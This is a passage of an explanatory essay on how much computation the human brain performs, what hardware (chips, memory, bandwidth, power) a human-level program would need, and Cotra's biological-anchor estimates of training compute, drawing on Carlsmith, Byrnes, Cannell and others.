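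| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit from an artificial neural network | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model has more detail than performance requires, and uses the computation it needs as his high estimate for firing. His range for firing is therefore the same as his range for synapses.

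Brains also learn while they work, mostly by changing their synapses. Carlsmith allows at most another 100 FLOP per spike for this. The usual way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them, and many lasting changes in the brain are too slow to need frequent calculation. But nobody knows how the brain learns, and he regards this as one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

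Neurons also signal in other ways, and some of the brain's other cells seem to process information too. Carlsmith accepts that several of these mechanisms matter but doubts that they would add much to the total computation. For instance, a neuron may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of the larger signalling molecules called peptides, which then affect a whole population of cells. His case is weaker for electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell to another. They act within a fraction of a millisecond, so a simulation might have to update them at every step. They would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

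The three parts of the estimate (synapses, firing and learning) add up to a high figure of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds off because the inputs are not that exact. His choice to count operations per spike rather than per time step matters much more. A simulation that did one operation at every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before any complications. That alone would raise the low figure by a factor of ten thousand, and finer time steps would raise it further. Owls locate sounds with neurons that can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and if the whole brain needed such precision, Carlsmith's range would be much too low.

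### How much one neuron might do

The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its signals. Dendrites can produce their own spikes and combine their inputs in complicated ways, but simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith discusses at length, tried to measure how complicated a single neuron's computation is. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, accounting for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single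 hidden layer was enough.

The larger network does about 5.7 million multiplications in its first layer and 3.4 million in the other six combined to predict one millisecond of a neuron's output. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is nearly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, twenty thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

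This estimates the brain's computation only if the size of the network measures what the neuron contributes to a person's performance, and it may not. Forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's other work. The network also had to predict the exact timing of spikes, which performance may not depend on, and the researchers expected that a smaller network could do the job. The final multiplication treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those have comparatively few synapses. Leaving out the cerebellum would lower the total only by a factor of about five. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a real neuron of this type a task that such a network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would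 be strong evidence against simple models of the neuron.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the report and now heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little computation. A model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches does 1,000 additions and then perhaps 10 FLOP to turn the sum into an output, or 1,010 FLOP in all. If the model instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP step, the branches use 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20. The total is then 1,120 FLOP, or 11 per cent more. Since the branches form a tree, the neuron cannot have more of these steps than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about eleven at most.

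But this argument compares models that process every input at every step, and it is weaker for estimates that count only spikes. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, the neuron gets about one input per millisecond, and a computer that recalculated a hundred branches every millisecond would use nearly all its computation on the branches. Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing requires.

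Other methods have also produced high estimates. Tim Dettmers, who later wrote *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015, counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the necessary level of detail between one that would require 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and one that would require 10²⁵. However, they were interested in copying brains, which may require more detail than matching the brain's abilities.

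### Scaling up from the eye

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, finds out what the computer needs, and multiplies. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that processes the picture before sending it down the optic nerve. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second, because people stop seeing separate pictures at about that rate. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the retina's work comes to:

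10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates the motion of objects, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that real retinas produce in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith roughly estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The networks may well use more computation than the task needs, since their designers wanted accurate predictions and had no need to save operations.

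The multiplier is also uncertain. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether one compares neurons, energy use, weight or synapses. Moravec defended using weight and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, preferred to count neurons, which would reduce Moravec's total to 10¹² or 10¹³. Across the full range of multipliers, Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, while the estimates based on neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These results differ too widely to establish much about the computation the brain needs.

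Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies images, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But sorting pictures into a thousand categories is a small part of what the visual cortex does, and the networks make mistakes that people do not. If classification took up 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and a network that matched people needed ten times as much computation, the estimate would be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 1 per cent and the factor of ten are both guesses, so Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones, though he thinks they offer some weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low.

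### What 20 watts allow

Physics may also supply a ceiling. The Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, equals *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature this comes to:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

The brain runs on about 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than

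20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

(Sandberg's version of the calculation gives 1.6 × 10²², because he uses an energy per bit that is less than half the value at body temperature.)

Converting this limit to FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit multiplication takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so a machine that does not keep the inputs erases at least eight bits each time. A 20-watt machine at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which limits it to just under 10²¹ such multiplications per second.

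It is also the most that a computer would *need*, provided that matching the brain does not take more of these operations than the brain's energy could power. This premise could fail, because some physical process in the brain might achieve, without erasing anything, a result that a digital computer can reach only through a long calculation. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, partly because several experts were confident of this and partly because his other methods give lower estimates.

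The brain is probably far below the ceiling. If it erased 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, it would be erasing at least seven million bits for every spike that arrives at a synapse. Neurons also use a lot of energy for purposes other than erasing bits. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the example of an axon, which uses energy in proportion to its length just to transmit a spike.

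Carlsmith briefly discusses one more method, based on communication. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals in the brain cross 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. In the few computers the group compared, the equivalent number rose in proportion to FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for the brain, the estimate would correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason the ratio should hold, since evolution and computer engineers may have divided resources very differently between moving data and calculating with it.

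### Carlsmith's conclusions

Assuming the right software, Carlsmith considers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough, and gives a probability of less than 10 per cent that more than 10²¹ is required. The 10¹⁵ figure is the midpoint of his mechanistic range, counting in powers of ten. Running the Izhikevich model for every neuron in the brain would also take about that much.

The probabilities reflect Carlsmith's own confidence after he consulted more than 30 experts. His background is in philosophy, not neuroscience, and he says neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

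Carlsmith's estimate can support claim 3 but can't refute it, because a machine with only 10¹² FLOP/s might run a more efficient program than the brain does. Paul Christiano, another adviser on the report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods use most of the brain and are close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks, an accurate measure of the brain's computation would be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this, and nobody has a list of such tasks.

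### A calculator inside a laptop

Byrnes argues that counting a system's smallest parts can be a misleading way to estimate the computation its abilities need. In his example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly on its processor, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation needs orders of magnitude more computation because it has to track thousands of transistors and wires that have nothing to do with the numbers. He suspects that modelling neurons is similarly wasteful, and that programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could implement them directly with perhaps a hundredth of the computation. He admits that he offers no justification for this factor.

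In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 one programmer was still struggling to get an exact emulator, a program that makes a PC behave like the console in every detail, to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times higher. Yet in the 1990s people had played recognizably the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using inexact emulators that generally needed patches for particular games. A still more detailed program, which simulated every transistor, could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, in real time on the fastest computer available in 2011.

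Carlsmith gives a similar warning by applying his own method to a chip, Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It can do about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

These examples are good evidence that counting small parts can greatly overestimate the computation needed, but not that it does so for the brain. Engineers design chips so that a programmer can ignore the transistors, but brains did not evolve to meet any such requirement. If brains exploit the peculiarities of their own cells, as Hinton suggested, a simulation may be able to leave out less detail. Even the least demanding emulators needed a PC with about eight times the console's clock speed, and their developers could look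 up how the console worked.

The brain shows some signs of redundancy. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity seems to vary in only about ten independent ways, which suggests that a model could treat many neurons as a group. Carlsmith says he would have looked into this next if he had had more time. Overall, he finds the arguments for a requirement below his range more convincing than the arguments for one above it.

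### From a gaming PC to a 286

Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's estimate. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher number would mean every neuron has as many synapses as a large cortical cell, and he thinks one FLOP per spike is enough. These changes give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s before he subtracts anything for the waste in simulating neurons, so he calls 10¹⁴ "a very conservative upper bound". The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Moravec's forecast of when cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ calculations per second was therefore about right, whether or not 10¹⁴ is a good estimate for the brain.

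In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that a gaming PC with one such card would be enough to run human-level AGI at human speed. He set a high standard, an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he allowed researchers three years to improve the program after the method became widely known. He kept the 75 per cent estimate when he corrected his assumptions about memory in June 2024.

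Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, objected in the comments that a graphics card cannot compute as sparingly as a brain does. He agreed that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second. But the card is fast only when it multiplies whole blocks of numbers, and in a model of the brain most of those numbers would be zeros. He estimated that the card would have to process 10¹⁵ connections a hundred times a second, which is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considered memory bandwidth a further obstacle. Carlsmith had noticed the same inefficiency in existing hardware and considered it an engineering problem. It is one, but an estimate for this particular card has to include the operations spent on zeros. Byrnes replied that the brain does not seem to get more thinking out of each operation than an artificial network does. He roughly estimated that the language model GPT-3 needs about a tenth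 of the computation that the brain's language areas use for a comparable amount of thinking. Cannell thought the two amounts were about equal, given the uncertainty.

Forecasters were less optimistic than Byrnes. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts at the time was that an AGI would use 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Part of the gap may arise because the forecasters had to predict what a real system would use, which may be much more than the best possible program would need. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with larger machines.

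The lowest estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, a 1982 Intel chip that executed one or two million instructions a second. He also would not be surprised if people could eventually do this on a 1995 home computer, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

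Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, and he doubts the one about the 286. The chip would be too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a video image many times a second, and it can address only 16 megabytes of memory. The video objection repeats Moravec's argument from the senses and has the same gap, since a clever program might ignore most of the image. The home computer of 1995 is harder to rule out. Evidence about how the brain works cannot do so, because the hardware would be sufficient even if people needed a thousand years to find the right program.

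## Turning the estimate into a machine

By FLOP/s alone, large enough machines already existed in 2020. Carlsmith put Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the top of his main range for the brain. But his estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he notes that shortages of these often hold back AI systems and brain models before FLOP/s does. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the simplified model of a neuron, ran into this when he simulated a brain. He had no room for 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. (A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, and a byte is eight bits.)

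### One byte per synapse

Suppose a program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure, and stores the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses in one byte. Suppose also that it looks up a synapse only when a spike arrives there, which happens about once a second per synapse at the top of Carlsmith's range. The program then needs 100 terabytes of storage and must read 100 terabytes per second.

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. NVIDIA lists its speed with 16-bit numbers as about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. However, Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, from a company that rents out such chips, labels this figure "w/ sparsity", which means that it includes operations the chip skips because a number is zero. Without those, the speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The program therefore needs:

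- for arithmetic, 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1 chip
- for bandwidth, 100 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 30 chips
- for storage, 100,000 ÷ 80 = 1,250 chips

One chip would meet the FLOP/s requirement, but the machine needs 1,250 to meet all three requirements. Together they can do more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the program would use less than a thousandth of that.

The result is similar for NVIDIA's newest AI chip, the Rubin GPU. NVIDIA lists its speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second and its memory as 288 gigabytes.

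| Requirement | Amount | H100s | Rubin GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 1 |
| Bandwidth | 100 terabytes per second | 30 | 6 |
| Storage | 100 terabytes | 1,250 | 348 |

Rubin GPUs come in racks of 72, so 348 of them need five racks. Two racks might be enough, because each rack also has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) lists that memory's bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes per second per CPU. With 36 CPUs in each rack, two racks could in theory hold all the synapses and read them once a second.

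Other assumptions could make the machine much larger. One byte stores only the strength of a synapse, not which neuron it leads to. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so a full list of connections would add nearly five bytes per synapse unless the program could compute the wiring from a rule, as Izhikevich's did. How often the program reads each synapse matters even more. Reading every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would require 100,000 terabytes per second, the bandwidth of about 30,000 H100s.

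### Why the arithmetic units sit idle

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it loads from memory. The program above does 10¹⁵ operations on 10¹⁴ bytes every second, so its intensity is 10. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle about 97 per cent of the time. This is why the program needs 30 chips to supply the bandwidth but only one to do the arithmetic.

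This imbalance has grown. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak FLOP/s of server chips increased 60,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth increased 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold. They also timed two language models of nearly the same size, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an ordinary Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has to load its numbers again for each one. The two models did about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer.

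Brains mostly avoid the problem because they keep memory and processing in the same place. A synapse both stores its strength and applies it to the arriving signal, so the strength doesn't have to be moved. A conventional computer has to move every strength from memory to separate arithmetic units. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after John von Neumann, who described the design in 1945.

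### How much information a brain holds

The program needs the 1,250 chips only if it has to store every synapse. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that it doesn't, because an adult brain holds at most about 10¹¹ bits of learned information. This is 12.5 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

Byrnes gets there by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers. They take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and he guesses that they could shrink to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about the topics it covers, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in one gigabyte. From brain scans and the effects of brain damage, he estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such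 knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes.

As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about ten gigabytes, and he thinks that rate is, if anything, too high. He adds that models for recognizing speech, analysing images or controlling robots can each be compressed to less than a gigabyte. It is hard to say what a brain that held hundreds of gigabytes would be storing.

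A brain may need 10¹⁴ synapses to hold so little information partly because it stores some of it many times. An image-recognition network can learn to detect edges once and use the same numbers all over the picture, whereas each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn this separately. The visual cortex is only 18 per cent of the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain, so Byrnes also offers a more general explanation. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses, while a computer can store it once and look it up each time.

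If Byrnes is right, the information easily fits on one H100, and the chip can read it all more than 250 times a second. Arithmetic is then the tightest requirement again. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in his forecast, has 24 gigabytes of memory and could read all the information about 80 times a second. It falls short of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a factor of 12, but Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is more than enough.

He also doubts that a mind needs to search its whole memory so often. People may not notice that a painting looks like an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, and then they see the resemblance at once. If the brain compared each new sight with everything it knew, nobody would need such reminders.

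### Doubts about the 12.5 gigabytes

Byrnes later found the figure "pretty shaky". A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thought that much English text might compress to about three gigabytes, but Peek had also memorized telephone directories, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 Byrnes said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. Two H100s or one Rubin GPU in a data centre could hold that much, but the information would not fit on the gaming card if the true figure is close to the new limit.

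In the same correction he separated the information a brain has learned from the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible patterns, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. Machine-learning researchers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. People keep learning all their lives, so a system that matches them may need much more memory than what it has learned takes up. Byrnes replies, without giving a measurement, that the extra capacity matters for less than 1 per cent of the brain's signals and that the rest could use a compact store.

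Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that the comparison assumes GPT-3 already had all the information that human-level language requires, even though it plainly could not do everything people do with language. Byrnes attributes this gap to how people learn and work things out, not to facts that GPT-3 lacked. If missing information caused some of the gap, his estimate would be too low.

Jacob Cannell, who had also criticized Byrnes's estimate of the arithmetic, raised the most serious difficulty, which is that compressed information usually takes more computation to use. A compact model such as GPT-3 uses nearly all its parameters for every token, while a larger circuit like the brain's can leave most of its connections idle at any given time. Cannell therefore thought that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need the bandwidth of about 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes doubts that the brain saves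 computation this way, because of his rough comparison of its language areas with GPT-3.

The objection matters because a machine is sufficient only if a single program can run within all its limits at once. The 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes from modelling synapses, and the 12.5 gigabytes comes from compressing language models. Nobody has shown that one program could run within both limits. Until someone does, estimates of the memory needed range from 12.5 gigabytes to 100 terabytes, a factor of 8,000, even if everyone agrees about the arithmetic.

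### Batching, sparse models and neuromorphic chips

AI companies keep their chips busy by batching, which means loading each number once and using it for many requests at the same time. If 30 copies of the brain program ran in step, the chip would do 300 operations for each byte it loads instead of 10. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte.

Copies can share storage too. Each needs its own memory for its current activity, say one byte for each of 10¹¹ neurons, or 100 gigabytes. A thousand copies would then need 200 terabytes, including the 100 terabytes of synapses they share. That would take 2,500 H100s, or 2.5 per copy, compared with 1,250 for a copy running alone. But the copies can share synapses only while those are identical. If each copy learned from its own experience, as people do, the machine would have to store the differences.

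Sparse models reduce the data a program reads. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only a few of its many parts for each token. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that virtually every leading AI model now has this design. The design saves arithmetic and bandwidth, but the machine still has to store all the parts, so it would still need 1,250 chips. Using less precise numbers would reduce that count. Gholami and colleagues report that trained models lose little accuracy with four bits per number, and if the same were true of synapses, 625 H100s would be enough.

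Neuromorphic chips spread memory among the processing units, as the brain does. Cannell expects them to be the next stage of computing, with memory bandwidth that matches their arithmetic speed. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system announced in 2024, has 1,152 chips, room for 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 such systems, which together could draw two megawatts.

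NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip also puts memory beside the arithmetic units, though it is not neuromorphic. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives up capacity for bandwidth and holds only about 500 megabytes. Byrnes's 12.5 gigabytes would fit on 25 of these chips, while 100 terabytes would take 200,000. NVIDIA pairs them with Rubin GPUs, which supply the missing capacity. Putting memory next to the arithmetic units relieves the bandwidth problem but doesn't reduce the amount of memory needed.

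### Twenty watts and a megawatt

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,250 of them draw up to 875 kilowatts, about 44,000 times as much as a brain. The five Rubin racks draw at most 227 kilowatts each, according to NVIDIA, or 1.1 megawatts in all. If Byrnes is right about memory and one H100 is enough, the chip draws only 35 times as much power as a brain. The figures for the H100 leave out cooling and the rest of the computer.

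The hardware can still be sufficient even if its electricity bill is high. The brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that physics allows human-level intelligence at that power, but not that a computer has to match it.

Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than his local minimum wage. At the same price, electricity for the 1,250 H100s would cost about $88 an hour. Renting the chips would cost far more, about $3,300 an hour at the $2.65 per H100 that Spheron listed in November 2026. Few employers would pay that for the work of one person, but a government or a large company could.

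Power does count against sufficiency when the claim includes a limit on it, as it does for a robot that runs on a battery. It would also count if the machine needed more power than anyone could supply. Even the very high estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, from the study of dendrites, does not clearly imply that much. The arithmetic would take 500,000 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt data centre, so 500,000 would need 1.25 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

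A buyer can also save money by accepting a slower machine. One H100 could read the 100 terabytes from solid-state drives at, for example, 10 gigabytes per second. Going through the synapses once would take 10,000 seconds, so the machine would need almost three hours for each second of human thought, and nearly 14 months for each hour. That is too slow for a conversation, though the machine might eventually prove a theorem.

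### What a claim of "enough hardware" must specify

To make a claim that others can check, its author has to give all of the following for the same program:

- the machine, including the type and number of chips and the connections between them
- its speed relative to a person, such as the time it takes to do an hour of human work
- the memory the program needs, including any room for further learning
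- the bandwidth, which depends on how often the program reads that memory and how many copies share each reading
- the power for the whole installation, with cooling, and any limit on the supply
- the cost of buying or renting the machine, and the number of copies that share it

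## Adding the cost of finding the program

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could supply the arithmetic for a human-level program, if someone had the program. Suppose the program has to be produced by machine learning on the same chip. If training takes as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, it will take 32 years. If it takes as much as all animal nervous systems did while human intelligence evolved, it will take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Both figures are for one attempt, and researchers usually need many.

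Even if existing computers could run a human-level program (claim 3), it may not be true that people can find one with the resources they have (claim 4). Moravec accepted claim 4 because he thought people could use technology to search as well as evolution had. Judging whether he was right requires an estimate of the resources the search would take.

### Cotra's six anchors

The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that could take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. This is close to human-level intelligence, but a model could transform the economy and still lack some human abilities. Her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work on the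 design. When she circulated the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation AI needs, taken from a quantity in biology. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that its estimate is roughly correct.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
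| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with ten times the brain's FLOP/s, learning from examples that last 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The same FLOP/s, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and examples that last 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with examples that last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
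| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with examples that last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent is for the possibility that training would take even more computation than the evolution anchor suggests.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation that brains have done. For the other four, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

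training compute = running compute per second × seconds per example × number of examples

She set the running compute at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. The number of training examples needed depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the training has to set. A network using that much compute would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled the networks of 2020, whereas the genome has only 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes.

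The length of an example, which she calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word in a text and could be years for running a company.

As a small-scale illustration, Cotra priced a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Each example lasts about an hour, since people need hours to learn a game. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP/s and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Her rule for the number of examples, 1,700 × P⁰·⁸ for P parameters, gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ of them, so the training takes

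10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. If the genome anchor were right, the same model would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried, with little success, to build models that learn new skills quickly, and she counted this as evidence against the genome anchor.

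The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do, and she suspected that evolution had tuned this ability over hundreds of millions of generations. Natural selection gets feedback about once a generation, so producing the same ability by training might also take months or years of experience for each example. However, a trainer can often replace a distant result with an immediate one. For example, small children brush their teeth to please their parents and form a habit that benefits them decades later. Cotra gave the most weight to horizons of hours or days.

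### A lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity, so the brain's total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra raised this by a factor of about 1,000 before using it, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and its program for the game DOTA played for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while human professionals train for a few. She also drew on Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Training a model seemed to her more like making something than running it.

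Another factor of ten came from ruling out amounts of computation that companies could already afford. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. She reasoned that if ten or a hundred times as much were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one.

AI companies have since gone far past the unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander. Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate from the research group Epoch AI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes' worth. According to Alexander's review, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of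 autumn 2026 would take nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A higher estimate for the brain would not change this comparison much. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of computation comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than the 2025 run. The brain would have to do more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a lifetime to exceed that run.

People disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI, but hardly anyone thought the first models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP were. This refutes the idea that this much computation produces intelligence whatever the learning method. Still, if the estimate for the brain is right, every child learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, so that amount is enough with some starting point and some learning method. If there is still no AGI, then the companies lack the starting point, the learning method or both, and the hardware overhang extends to training.

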